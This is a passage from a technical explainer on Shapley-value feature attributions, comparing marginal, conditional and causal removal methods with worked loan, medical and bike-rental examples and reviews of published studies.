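$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(b_1x_1+rb_2x_1)+\tfrac12(b_1x_1-rb_1x_2)=b_1x_1+\tfrac r2\,(b_2x_1-b_1x_2).$$

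The attribution to savings is $b_2x_2$ minus the same correction, so conditional removal moves credit from one feature to the other. Income gains $\tfrac r2b_2x_1$ because it predicts savings, which the model uses. It loses $\tfrac r2b_1x_2$ because, when savings are added first, they already predict part of income.

Now suppose the model doesn't use savings, so $b_1=1$ and $b_2=0$, and the correlation between income and savings is 0.8. For an applicant whose income is 1.5 standard deviations above average and whose savings are 1 standard deviation above, marginal removal gives income an attribution of 1.5 and savings 0, while conditional removal gives them 1.1 and 0.4.

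The marginal score measures how much the output would change if the bank entered this applicant's savings in place of someone else's and left the income entry alone. It is zero because the model doesn't use savings. The conditional score measures how much the bank learns about the output from the applicant's savings. Learning the savings raises the bank's best guess of the output from 0 to 0.8 if it knows nothing else, and doesn't change the guess if it already knows the income. The conditional score is the average of these two changes, 0.4.

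An applicant with average income and the same savings has an output of 0. Both marginal scores are 0, but the conditional scores are 0.4 for savings and −0.4 for income. The income score is negative because applicants with these savings tend to have above-average incomes. The −0.4 would be wrong as a description of how the formula treats an average income.

As the correlation approaches 1, $x_1$ and $x_2$ become equal and each feature's conditional score approaches half the output, regardless of the coefficients. The marginal scores still follow the coefficients, so two models that divide the weight differently between these near-duplicate features get different marginal scores, even though their outputs are almost the same for every real applicant.

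### Removal as an intervention on the inputs

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a four-step argument that marginal removal, which Lundberg and Lee had offered as an approximation, is itself the right definition.

1. An attribution explains why an algorithm produced its output, and the algorithm's inputs cause that output. This is true whatever the causal relations outside the computer. A disease causes its symptoms, but in a diagnostic program the symptoms that a doctor enters cause the diagnosis.
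2. The inputs are distinct from the person's true features. Normally the bank enters the applicant's true income, so the two are equal, but it could type in any other number without changing what the applicant earns.
3. To find out what some inputs contribute, one should set them to their observed values and see how the average output changes. Setting a variable is an intervention, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as $do(X_S=x_S)$ to distinguish it from merely observing that $X_S=x_S$.
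4. Typing a value into one field leaves the other fields alone, so the remaining inputs keep the joint distribution they had before.

It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})],$$

which is marginal removal. Because the fourth step also preserves the dependence among the removed inputs, the argument favours drawing them jointly over drawing each one separately.

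Janzing and colleagues illustrate the problem with two bits that are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model is $f=x_1$. Under conditional removal, the average output is 1/2 with nothing known and $x_1$ as soon as either bit is known. The second bit, which the model ignores, therefore gets

$$\phi_2=\tfrac12\left(x_1-\tfrac12\right)+\tfrac12(x_1-x_1)=\tfrac{x_1}{2}-\tfrac14.$$

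For the input $(1,1)$, both bits score 0.25. Marginal removal instead gives the first bit 0.5 and the second 0.

If Janzing and colleagues are right, better estimates of conditional averages do not improve SHAP. They cite the work of Aas and colleagues as an example of the mistake of trying to improve it this way. They acknowledge that the 2016 paper on Quantitative Input Influence already contained their main idea.

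The argument depends mostly on its first and third steps. Someone who wants to know how the algorithm works has little reason to object to either. But the third step replaces the question of someone who wants to know what they can learn about the output by observing a feature with a question about intervention.

Janzing and colleagues also report numerical evidence, but it adds little to the argument. In linear models of simulated data with 3 and 10 features, and of variables from a smartphone motion dataset, they found that marginal scores had much smaller errors than conditional ones. They treated the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average as the correct score. For a linear model, that is the marginal score by definition, so any error in the marginal scores could only come from estimation. They chose this standard because its terms add up to the difference between the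 output and its average, but the conditional scores add up to the same total.

### Axioms for the model and axioms for v(S)

Shapley's dummy axiom is about $v$, and the second bit changes $v$ under conditional removal, so the bit's score does not violate the axiom. Sundararajan and Najmi restate the axioms as requirements on the model $f$, which they consider the natural reading, and look for cases where conditional removal violates them. One of their examples has three possible rows, with $\epsilon$ very small.

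| Probability | $x$ | $y$ | Model $y^2$ | Model $x$ | Model $y^2+x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon$ | 5 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| $(1-\epsilon)/2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $(1-\epsilon)/2$ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The model $y^2$ ignores $x$, and its average output is about 2.5. For the input $(5,5)$, a value of 5 in either feature identifies the first row, so whichever feature is added first raises the average to 25. Conditional removal splits this increase equally, so each feature scores about 11.25. The linear model in the diabetes study ignored seven of the ten features, and conditional removal gave those seven non-zero scores too. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) includes the result that an unused feature gets a conditional score of zero if it is independent of all the others.

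Sundararajan and Najmi use the same table to argue that conditional removal violates linearity. Feature $y$ gets 22.5 in the model $y^2$ and 0 in the model $x$, so under linearity it should get 22.5 in their sum, but it gets 13.25.

But this calculation treats $y^2$ as a model whose only feature is $y$, and $x$ as a model whose only feature is $x$. If both features receive scores in both models, $y$ gets 11.25 in the first and 2 in the second, which add up to 13.25. Conditional averages are linear in the model, so linearity cannot fail while the list of features stays the same. The example shows that conditional scores depend on which features are on the list. That may also explain the large failures reported for an ensemble of two small trees, since such trees often use different features.

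Another of their failures is harder to dismiss. The model $100x+y$ increases with $y$, and the rows $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are equally likely. Going from $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$ raises the output from 100 to 101 but lowers the conditional score of $y$ from 16.1 to −7.9. The score is higher at $y=0$ because $y$ is 0 only when $x$ is 1, which makes the output 100. A user who compared the two scores would conclude that the model penalises a higher $y$.

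Marginal removal can fail a model-level requirement as well. Suppose $f=x_1+x_2$, the features are independent, and each is either 1 or 2. If $x_1$ is 2 in 90% of rows and $x_2$ is 2 in 50%, then at the input $(2,2)$ marginal removal gives $x_1$ a score of 0.1 and $x_2$ a score of 0.5, although swapping the two features never changes the model's output. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues disagree, on the grounds that a value further from its average contributes more to the difference between the output and the average output.

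| Requirement on the model | Fixed baseline | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores add up to the output minus the reference average | yes | yes | yes |
| Unused features get zero | yes | yes | no |
| Scores for a sum of models are the sums of their scores | yes | yes | yes, for a fixed list of features |
| If the model increases with a feature, so does its score | yes | yes | no |
| Features that the model treats alike get equal scores when their values are equal | if their baseline values are equal | if the data treat them alike | if the data treat them alike |

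For a fixed baseline, Sundararajan and Najmi also prove a uniqueness theorem about the model itself. Under minor technical conditions, no other method satisfies all of linearity, dummy, symmetry, the monotonicity requirement in the fourth row, and invariance to feature units.

Whether an unused feature should get zero is a separate question. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) describes the usual axioms as often too restrictive for explaining models. People who care about indirect influence object specifically to the dummy requirement, because it gives zero to an unused feature even if that feature affects the output through features the model does use.

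### Scores as information

A lender that never looks at race can still discriminate through neighbourhood. Marginal removal then gives race a score of zero, while conditional removal gives it credit to the extent that it predicts the inputs the model uses. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) connects this with an earlier position in algorithm auditing that a feature's information includes whatever the remaining features reveal about it. On that view, the 0.4 for savings reflects a proxy relationship.

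Frye and colleagues defend conditional scores on similar grounds and add a result about optimal models. Suppose the model outputs the true probability of an outcome $y$, so that $f(x)=p(y\mid x)$. Then

$$v(S)=\int p(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S)\,p(y\mid x_S,x_{\bar S})\,dx_{\bar S}=p(y\mid x_S).$$

The model no longer appears on the right-hand side. If the bank's model gave the exact probability of default, the conditional score for savings would be the average change in that probability when the bank learns an applicant's savings, taken over the orders in which it could learn the features.

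Frye and colleagues checked this with exact matching on their ten drug-use features. They trained a random forest to predict whether a person had used LSD and averaged its conditional scores over the data. They then trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 coalitions and computed Shapley values using each forest's accuracy as $v(S)$. The two sets of scores agreed. TreeSHAP's scores for the original forest were closer to the marginal scores.

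The agreement confirms that the result can hold approximately for an ordinary model. It doesn't show which scores better explain the original forest, because retraining on each coalition is designed to measure predictive information. The result also requires a nearly optimal model. Conditional scores always describe what a feature reveals about the model's output, which matches what it reveals about the outcome only when the model is nearly optimal. If the bank's formula predicts default poorly, savings still get 0.4 for predicting the formula's output.

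### Does the choice depend on purpose?

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee recommend marginal removal for explaining a particular model and conditional removal for learning about the world. They support this with three experiments on linear models.

The first used health survey data on 25,535 people. The researchers predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, and left out body mass index. Marginal removal gave body mass index a score of zero. Conditional removal gave it a substantial score when they included it among the features to explain, and the scores of the other features shrank. They suggest that this could help detect when a model implicitly relies on a sensitive feature that its developers excluded, though they note that a simple correlation analysis could also find proxies for such a feature.

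In the second experiment, they trained a logistic regression on loans from the lending site LendingClub to predict default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by score, replaced up to ten of them with their averages in that order, and recorded how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell far more when the features were ranked by marginal scores than when they were ranked by conditional scores.

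This result follows algebraically from the log odds being linear in the features. Setting feature $i$ to its average $\mu_i$ changes the log odds by $-\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, which is the marginal score with its sign reversed. Replacing features from highest marginal score to lowest therefore lowers the log odds at least as much as replacing the same number in any other order.

Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, ran a similar test with a linear model of house prices in 200 towns and found that the best score depended on how they replaced values. When they used ordinary averages, the marginal scores again did best. When they used the average expected given the town's unchanged features, a component of the conditional score did best. They point out that the formulas predict both outcomes for any linear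 model.

The third experiment, on biological discovery, used the measured activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. The researchers simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their scores. The conditional ranking included more of the 40 genes down to each position in the list than the marginal ranking, which was still better than chance.

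The two-feature formula suggests why. Suppose gene A affects the response, gene B does not, and their correlation is 0.9. If the Lasso picks B instead of A, with a coefficient of 0.9, A's marginal score is zero for every patient. Conditional removal helps here because it spreads credit between the correlated genes. A's score becomes $\tfrac{0.9}{2}\times0.9\,x_A\approx0.41x_A$, so A enters the ranking. But spreading credit hurts if the Lasso correctly picks A, with a coefficient of 1, because B then gets a score of $0.45x_B$ despite having no effect on the response.

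Chen and his co-authors also spread the credit by changing the model. They replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, which tends to share weight among correlated features, and used marginal scores. These scores recovered more of the true genes than marginal scores from the Lasso, and about as many as conditional scores from the Lasso. Tuning and fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while estimating the matrices for the conditional scores took six hours on a 2018 laptop.

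The experiments give only weak evidence that the choice depends on purpose. The main support for this claim comes from the definitions, which measure different things even in the two-bit example. As Michiels and colleagues object, the label "true to the data" is too simple, because conditional scores also depend on the model.

The purpose of an attribution does not always determine which of the two methods to use. A rejected applicant who plans to earn more wants to know the effect of a real change in income, which may also change savings, debt and everything else on the form. Marginal removal keeps the other entries at their usual distribution, while conditional removal lets them vary with income even when income does not affect them.

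### Interventions in the world

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, address this case. They agree with Janzing and colleagues that removal is about intervention, but they reject the separation of a model's inputs from the features of the real world. In their value function,

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)],$$

the intervention changes the applicant, and the remaining features respond through whatever causal links exist.

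If a higher income leads people to save more, setting income to $x_1$ changes expected savings to $rx_1$, but setting savings does not change income. Then $v(\text{income})=b_1x_1+rb_2x_1$ and $v(\text{savings})=b_2x_2$, so income's score is $b_1x_1+\tfrac r2b_2x_1$. The correction in the conditional formula has one term for each direction of influence, and the causal score includes only the terms that correspond to a real effect. The last column shows the applicant from the earlier example, where the model ignores savings.

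| Source of the correlation | Causal score of income | Scores of income and savings |
|---|---|---|
| A common cause | $b_1x_1$ | 1.5 and 0 |
| Income affects savings | $b_1x_1+\tfrac r2b_2x_1$ | 1.5 and 0 |
| Savings affect income | $b_1x_1-\tfrac r2b_1x_2$ | 1.1 and 0.4 |
| Each affects the other | $b_1x_1+\tfrac r2(b_2x_1-b_1x_2)$ | 1.1 and 0.4 |

The causal scores equal the marginal ones when income and savings share a common cause, and the conditional ones when the two features affect each other. All four cases can produce the same joint distribution of income and savings, so the bank cannot determine which row applies from applicant records, however many it has.

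Heskes and colleagues illustrate the difference with bike rentals in Washington, D.C. Their model predicted 6,117 rentals for 10 October 2012 and 6,241 for 3 December, and both days were about 13 °C. Marginal removal explained the two predictions in almost the same way, mainly by temperature. But 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December, and under the causal method both season and temperature received credit, in different proportions for the two days. Heskes and colleagues argue that marginal scores leave out root causes, such as genetic markers, that affect the output only through other features. Janzing and colleagues could reply that the model's calculation is almost identical for the two days.

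*Asymmetric Shapley values* proposes an alternative that keeps conditional removal but averages only over orders in which causes arrive before their effects. If income affects savings, income then gets the full $rb_2x_1$ for its indirect effect instead of half. Heskes and colleagues object that the result can change abruptly with an irrelevant assumption. For example, a model might output 1 when two independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, differ, and 0 otherwise. When the output is 1, each bit's score is 1/4. If the analyst assumes that the first bit precedes the second in the causal order but has no effect on it, the asymmetric scores change to 0 and 1/2.

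Causal scores require knowledge that applicant records don't contain. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) compares the requirements. Asymmetric scores need an order of the features from causes to effects. Causal Shapley values need at least a partial order, and the analyst must also judge whether features of equal rank in it are correlated because of a common cause or because they affect each other. A third variant, do-Shapley, explains the real outcome instead of the model's output and needs the full causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects.

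A good causal graph can reduce the amount of data needed. If it has no loops or hidden common causes, the distribution of the removed features after an intervention is the product of each removed feature's distribution given its direct causes. If each of 20 features has at most three direct causes, the bank needs 20 distributions with at most three conditions each, whereas conditional removal can require a distribution given 19 features. The graph can also save computing time. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) uses the fact that some interventions become redundant once others are in place. Without a sparse graph, Heskes and colleagues had to use the same estimators as conditional removal, and chose the Gaussian one.

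*Causal SHAP* (2025) tries to avoid needing prior knowledge by learning the graph from the data with the PC algorithm, which tests whether pairs of features are independent given others. These tests cannot determine which way the arrow points in the income and savings example. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) attributes the output to the arrows instead of the features, and argues that interventions on whole features cannot separate the contributions of individual arrows.

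### Splitting the conditional score

Michiels and colleagues would rather report both effects than make the user choose. They start with a model that copies its first input and ignores the second, and consider it in two settings. In a court, the inputs are a previous conviction and race, and the model predicts reoffending. In a hospital, the inputs are a high heart rate and obesity, and the model predicts the risk of a heart attack. They argue that the defendant should see a score of zero for race, while the patient should see a nonzero score for obesity, because losing weight might lower the heart rate.

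Each time a feature joins a coalition $S$, conditional removal does two things: it puts the feature's value into the model, and it updates the distribution of the features still missing. The method records the two changes separately:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[f(x_{S\cup i},X_{\text{rest}})\mid x_S]-\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid x_S]}_{\text{interventional part}}\;+\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid x_{S\cup i}]-\mathbb{E}[f(x_{S\cup i},X_{\text{rest}})\mid x_S]}_{\text{dependent part}}.$$

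In the linear example, averaging over the two orders gives income an interventional part of $b_1x_1-\tfrac r2b_1x_2$ and a dependent part of $\tfrac r2b_2x_1$. If the model ignores savings, savings get an interventional part of 0 and a dependent part of 0.4. In the court and hospital example, if the two inputs agree 70% of the time and both are 1, the second input gets an interventional part of 0 and a dependent part of 0.1. Reporting both parts lets the defendant and the patient each use the one that concerns them.

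Heskes and colleagues had already split causal scores into direct and indirect effects in the same way. The version by Michiels and colleagues needs no causal graph, so its dependent part measures only association. Obesity would get the same 0.1 if a third condition caused both obesity and a high heart rate, but losing weight would then not lower the patient's risk.

The interventional part also differs from the marginal score. In the example with the ignored savings, income has an interventional part of 1.1 and a marginal score of 1.5, because the interventional part compares income with the income expected given the savings. The split does not reduce the data required, since both parts use conditional distributions.

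*Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) also tries to combine the two aims. When the features of the model $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2$ are dependent, conditional scores do not resemble the terms of its formula. The paper proposes replacing the conditional average with a different projection of the model onto each set of features, which accounts for the dependence and gives scores closer to the formula.

### Causal context

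Conditional scores can mislead even when the question is about the world and the model is perfect. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, consider patients who ignored the instruction to skip breakfast before a blood test. Their glucose reading is

$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U,$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, $Y$ is 1 for the 15% of patients with diabetes and 0 for the others, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast and diabetes are independent.

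For a patient with a reading of 135 and a breakfast of 60, the formula implies a 66% probability of diabetes. With the same reading and a breakfast of 85, the probability is about 3%, because the food explains the high glucose. Conditional Shapley values therefore give large breakfasts negative scores, and a careless reader might conclude that carbohydrates protect against diabetes. The negative scores result from what statisticians call collider bias, in which two independent causes become associated once we know their common effect.

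Martin and Haufe keep the observation of the feature under study but replace the other known features, its context, with interventions:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_j,do(S)]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(S)].$$

Setting a patient's glucose by intervention gives no information about what caused the reading, so breakfast stays independent of diabetes and gets a score of zero. Glucose still gets credit, and its score includes the correction for breakfast. In a second simulation, a high body mass index had a negative association with diabetes under conventional Shapley values and a positive one under the new scores, which matches the simulated process.

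The scores generally no longer add up to the output because the method treats each feature differently from its context. The method also needs a causal graph without hidden common causes, and two fitted models for every feature and context. The one application to real data used protein measurements, for which the causal graph was known but the correct scores were not.

Martin and Haufe also compute the causal scores of Heskes and colleagues for this example and call the negative score for breakfast spurious. It is spurious as a statement about diabetes, but it describes the model correctly, because a good diagnostic model lowers its output when the breakfast entry goes up.

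The breakfast example also shows that a model's response to its inputs supports only limited inferences about the world. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* that, under certain conditions, changing one input while holding the others fixed has a non-zero average effect exactly when that feature is a direct cause of the outcome. The model must reproduce the true conditional probabilities, the data must reflect every causal link, there must be no unobserved variables, and no feature can be an effect of the outcome. Glucose is an effect of diabetes, so the last condition fails. If some causes are unobserved, a feature can show an effect without being a cause, and if an unobserved cause has no observed stand-in, the effects can't be interpreted causally at all.

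### A dilemma for both methods

Kumar and colleagues describe the choice between conditional and marginal removal as a catch-22. On the conditional side, besides the many distributions to estimate, they object that the scores depend on which redundant features the analyst includes. Suppose the bank's records list savings twice, in dollars and in euros. The model ignores both, and the applicant has the same income and savings as before. Income adds 1.5 if it arrives first and 0.7 after either record of savings, and with three features it arrives first only a third of the time:

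$$\phi_{\text{income}}=\tfrac13\times1.5+\tfrac23\times0.7\approx0.97.$$

Its score falls from 1.1 to 0.97, and the two records of savings together get 0.53 instead of 0.4, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. Two auditors could therefore report different degrees of reliance on a sensitive feature because one of them listed a duplicate. They could prevent this by scoring each group of duplicates as a single feature, but there is no obvious rule for features with a correlation of 0.8.

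Some of these objections apply even when the features are independent and the two methods agree. If $f=x_1x_2$ and both features average zero, each feature gets half the output, whatever the two values are. For the input $(3,0.1)$, both scores are 0.15, although raising $x_2$ by 1 would add 3 to the output and raising $x_1$ by 1 would add only 0.1. A positive score also doesn't mean that raising the feature would raise the output. With the single-feature model $f=2-(x-1)^2$ and a standard normal $x$, the input $x=1$ gets a score of 2, but the output is already at its maximum there.

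Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are unsuitable as a general measure of feature importance and recommend methods designed for specific uses. The product and parabola examples support the narrower conclusion that an average over coalitions is a poor guide to the effect of a small change in one feature. The duplicate records are a problem only for conditional removal, since marginal removal gives both of them zero. Kumar and colleagues object to marginal removal because it runs the model on combinations of values absent from its training data. For instance, if a third feature is always the product of the first two, almost every replacement violates that relationship.

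## Model outputs on unrealistic inputs

Marginal removal combines feature values from different people, and some of the combinations are impossible. To explain the output for a 22-year-old applicant, a bank might keep the age and take the years of employment from a 58-year-old in its records. It would then run its model on a 22-year-old who has worked for 30 years. *Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2022) gives the examples of people who finished high school before they were born and patients whose systolic blood pressure is below their diastolic.

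An *off-data input* is a combination of values that the data distribution would never or almost never produce. Dependent features make such inputs common. Suppose two features are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9. In real rows, they differ by more than 1.34 standard deviations about once in 370 cases. If one value comes from the applicant and the other from a random row, they differ by that much about a third of the time.

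The loan example has this problem. None of the bank's ten past applicants has a high income, low debt and a short time in the job. When the bank keeps the income and debt of the applicant with three yeses and takes time in the job from each past applicant, five of the ten values are short. Half of the outputs in that average are therefore for a combination that no past applicant had.

### Two models that agree on every record

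Training fits a model to the training rows, so its output for a combination of feature values that never occurs in them depends mostly on the model's form. A linear model extends its straight line, a decision tree uses the value of whichever leaf covers the empty region, and a neural network's output can depend on its random starting weights. Jullum and colleagues consider such outputs of little practical relevance, yet almost all the other Shapley software they survey computes only marginal scores.

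Suppose the bank has an altered version of its loan model that gives 0 instead of 0.7 to applicants with a high income, low debt and a short time in the job. The altered model's outputs match the original's for all ten past applicants and for the new one.

| Model and removal | Income | Debt | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, marginal | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Altered model, marginal | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
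| Either model, conditional from exact matches | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Under marginal removal, time in the job goes from the least important feature to the most important. The conditional scores stay the same because exact matching uses only the model's outputs for people in the records.

Marginal scores can also differ between two models when neither produces strange outputs. In the example from Kumar and colleagues, the third feature is always the product of two independent normal features, so a model that returns $x_3$ and a model that returns $x_1x_2$ agree on every possible row. For the input $(2,3,6)$, marginal removal gives the three features scores of 0, 0 and 6 in the model $x_3$, but 3, 3 and 0 in the model $x_1x_2$. Conditional removal gives 1, 1 and 4 in both.

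Frye and colleagues give the general argument. If $n$ features depend on only $d$ hidden variables, with negligible noise, the features satisfy $n-d$ constraints, such as $x_3-x_1x_2=0$. Adding a multiple of a constraint's left-hand side to a model changes its formula but not its outputs on real data. Many formulas therefore give the same outputs there, and marginal scores depend on which one the model uses. Someone can exploit this to hide a model's reliance on a sensitive feature.

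### When the difference is worth knowing

An auditor may want to know which formula the model uses. If a software fault corrupts the column that stores $x_3$, the model $x_3$ will fail but the model $x_1x_2$ will not. The marginal scores, unlike the conditional scores, reflect this difference. The causal case for marginal removal rests on the same interest in the function itself.

The difference also matters if the bank expects its applicants to change. Suppose it starts lending to recent graduates, many of whom have high incomes, low debt and new jobs. The altered model would give 0 to every graduate with that combination. The bank could not have foreseen this from conditional scores based on the old records, because those scores are the same for both models.

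Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, accept that marginal methods serve a different purpose, which is to describe the model's behaviour across the entire input space. They think this has few practical uses, but the example of the graduates suggests that it has at least some.

But marginal scores are a crude way to look for such problems. The rise in the job score from 0.06 to 0.20 does not show which combination caused it, and a change in the outputs for ordinary applicants could have produced the same rise. The bank would learn more by running the model on a high earner with low debt and a new job. The scores also weight each combination by how often random mixing produces it, which may be very different from how often it will occur among future applicants.

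How much the objection matters therefore depends on who wants the explanation. A rejected applicant wants to understand a decision about a real person, and the model's outputs for people who do not exist should not change that explanation. Someone testing the model for faults has a reason to care about those outputs.

### Explanations that go wrong off the data

Frye and colleagues tested marginal explanations on a problem with a known answer. They generated 10,000 rows of 20 features. Every feature is a noisy reading of one hidden bit, except in the 1% of rows that are outliers, where the first five features are noisy readings of the opposite bit. An isolation forest, a tree-based method for detecting unusual rows, identified the outliers with 100% accuracy at every noise level. The researchers counted an explanation as correct if the first five features received the five highest scores.

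About a quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level, and two thirds were wrong at the highest. Conditional removal had a much lower error rate at every noise level.

Suppose the calculation keeps ten of the outlier's normal features, all close to 1, and fills in the other ten from a row whose hidden bit is 0. This happens often because half of the rows have that bit. The resulting row has ten values close to 1 and ten close to 0, while a real outlier has a split of fifteen and five. The forest can flag the resulting row as an outlier even though it contains none of the outlier's five deviating values, and some of the credit then goes to normal features.

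This is good evidence that marginal removal can point to the wrong features when the question is what makes a real row unusual. It is weaker evidence about what an analyst would gain by switching to conditional removal, because Frye and colleagues took the conditional distributions from the formulas that generated the data. An analyst would have to estimate them, though that would be unusually easy here because a single hidden bit is behind all 20 features.

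They found a related effect in a network that classifies images of handwritten digits. Under marginal removal, most of each pixel's score came from large coalitions, in which few pixels are replaced. When fewer pixels were kept, the images were mixtures of different digits and the network's outputs carried little information. Under conditional removal, even much smaller coalitions contributed to the scores.

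Another experiment used US census records of about 49,000 people. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then trained a second version whose output hardly responded to the entry for sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of the people and were equally accurate. For the second version, the average marginal score for sex was zero. The average conditional scores were similar for both versions.

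Both results are accurate descriptions, because the second network ignores the sex entry while its other inputs still carry information about sex. The zero would mislead a regulator who wants to know whether men and women get different predictions. However, 98.5% agreement does not prove that predictions for men and women differ by the same amount in both networks, since the 1.5% of cases where the networks disagree could fall mostly on one group. Comparing each network's predictions for men and women would settle this.

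### Negative shares of accuracy

Frye and colleagues also explained the probability that the model gave to the true outcome, and averaged the scores over a whole dataset. They interpret a feature's average as its contribution to the model's accuracy. On a small simulated dataset, marginal removal gave one of the two features a negative average, as if it made the model worse. It also gave a large negative average to one measurement in a model of abalone age. The conditional averages were positive.

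They suggest reading the simulated features as the severity of a disease and the intensity of its treatment. A version with invented numbers shows where the negative sign comes from. Half of the patients are severely ill. Of these, 90% receive intense treatment, compared with 10% of the others. The risk of death is

$$f=0.2+0.7\,\text{severity}-0.1\,\text{treatment},$$

and the model reproduces it exactly.

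| Removal | Severity | Treatment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.217 | −0.023 | 0.194 |
| Conditional | 0.140 | 0.054 | 0.194 |

In this example, 73% of treated patients die, compared with 27% of untreated patients, because the treated patients are sicker. Marginal removal gives treatment a score of −0.05 for every treated patient, which indicates a shift towards survival even though most of them die. Conditional removal also accounts for the association between treatment and severity.

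Frye and colleagues blame the negative average on the weight that marginal removal gives to rare combinations, such as severely ill patients without treatment. But the model in this example also predicts correctly for those patients, so poor extrapolation cannot be the cause. The negative sign shows that marginal scores do not divide up a model's accuracy, but they can still correctly describe the formula, in which treatment does lower the risk.

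### Permutation and extrapolation

The most detailed evidence on how models behave on unrealistic inputs comes from research on permutation importance. This method shuffles one feature's column and measures how much the model's error grows. It removes one feature marginally and keeps all the others, as in the last step of a Shapley calculation.

In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) simulated an outcome that is a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five of the features had a weight of 1. When all the features were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear regressions ranked them correctly. The researchers then gave two of the five a correlation of 0.9. Forests and networks trained on 2,000 rows ranked these two above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. The linear regressions still ranked all ten correctly.

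To find the cause, Hooker and Mentch trained forests on 200 rows in which the outcome depended only on $x_1$, and $x_2$ was correlated with $x_1$. Where there were data, the forests' outputs changed only with $x_1$. In the empty corner with high $x_1$ and low $x_2$, some trees used the average outcome of rows where both features are high, and others used rows where both are low. So the forests' outputs there also depended on $x_2$, and shuffling moved many rows into that corner. Neural networks failed differently, with outputs that varied much more over 100 retrainings in the empty corners than near the data.

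If the true relationship is linear, a linear model fitted to real rows also holds for unrealistic combinations of feature values. Extrapolation error therefore depends on both the model and the data, and correlated features alone do not prove that marginal attribution scores are wrong.

More training data helped only partly. In a version where the two correlated features had a smaller weight than the other three, weak correlation distorted the ranking in small samples but not in large ones. With strong correlation, the distortion shrank as the data grew but remained at 5,000 rows. New rows fall where the old ones did, so they add little information about the empty corners.

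Hooker and Mentch recommend two alternatives to ordinary permutation: drawing the shuffled feature from its distribution given the others, or retraining the model without it. The first requires the conditional distribution, which was known in the simulation, and the second requires an extra model. In the simulation, these methods produced the same ranking and gave correlated features less importance because each could partly replace the other. On hourly bike-rental data, temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation but low after retraining.

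In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) repeat the criticism and propose three replacements that reduce or eliminate extrapolation. One uses knockoffs, artificial copies of the features that preserve their correlations, and builds them with a Gaussian transformation. Like the Gaussian estimators of conditional removal, this method relies on an assumption about the data's distribution instead of on matching rows.

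### How far scores can move

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove limits on how much scores can change when the model or the explained input changes. Each removal method has the better guarantee in one of the two cases.

For a change of model from $f$ to $f'$, let $Q$ be the probability that a replacement draw lands among realistic inputs. Suppose the two models differ by at most $\delta$ on those inputs, and no output exceeds $B$ in absolute value. Then

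$$|v_f(S)-v_{f'}(S)|\le \delta\,Q+2B\,(1-Q).$$

Under conditional removal, every draw is realistic, so $Q=1$ and the limit is $\delta$. Under marginal removal, $Q$ can be much smaller. In the loan example with income and debt kept, $Q$ is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0, so only the second term remains.

For Shapley values, the distance between two models' sets of scores is at most $2\sqrt d$ times the largest difference between the models' outputs. With conditional removal, that largest difference is taken only over realistic inputs, while with marginal removal and fixed baselines it is taken over all inputs. Models that agree on all realistic inputs must therefore get equal scores under conditional removal, a property Lin and colleagues call *strong implementation invariance*. Marginal removal has the weak version, which guarantees equal scores only if the models agree on every input.

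The ranking is reversed when the model stays the same and the explained input changes slightly. Suppose the model's output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The same limit then holds for $v(S)$ under marginal removal or a fixed baseline. Under conditional removal, it rises to

$$L+2BM,$$

where $M$ limits how quickly the distribution of the removed features changes with the kept ones. Moving the applicant a little changes both the kept values and the replacements.

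For two normal features with correlation $r$, Lin and colleagues' formula for $M$ becomes $\tfrac12\sqrt{2r/(1-r^2)}$. If the model outputs probabilities, $B=1$ and the extra term is $2M$, which is 0 for independent features, about 2.1 at a correlation of 0.8, and about 10 at 0.99. If the distribution jumps, as incomes might at retirement age, no finite $M$ exists and the theorem gives no guarantee.

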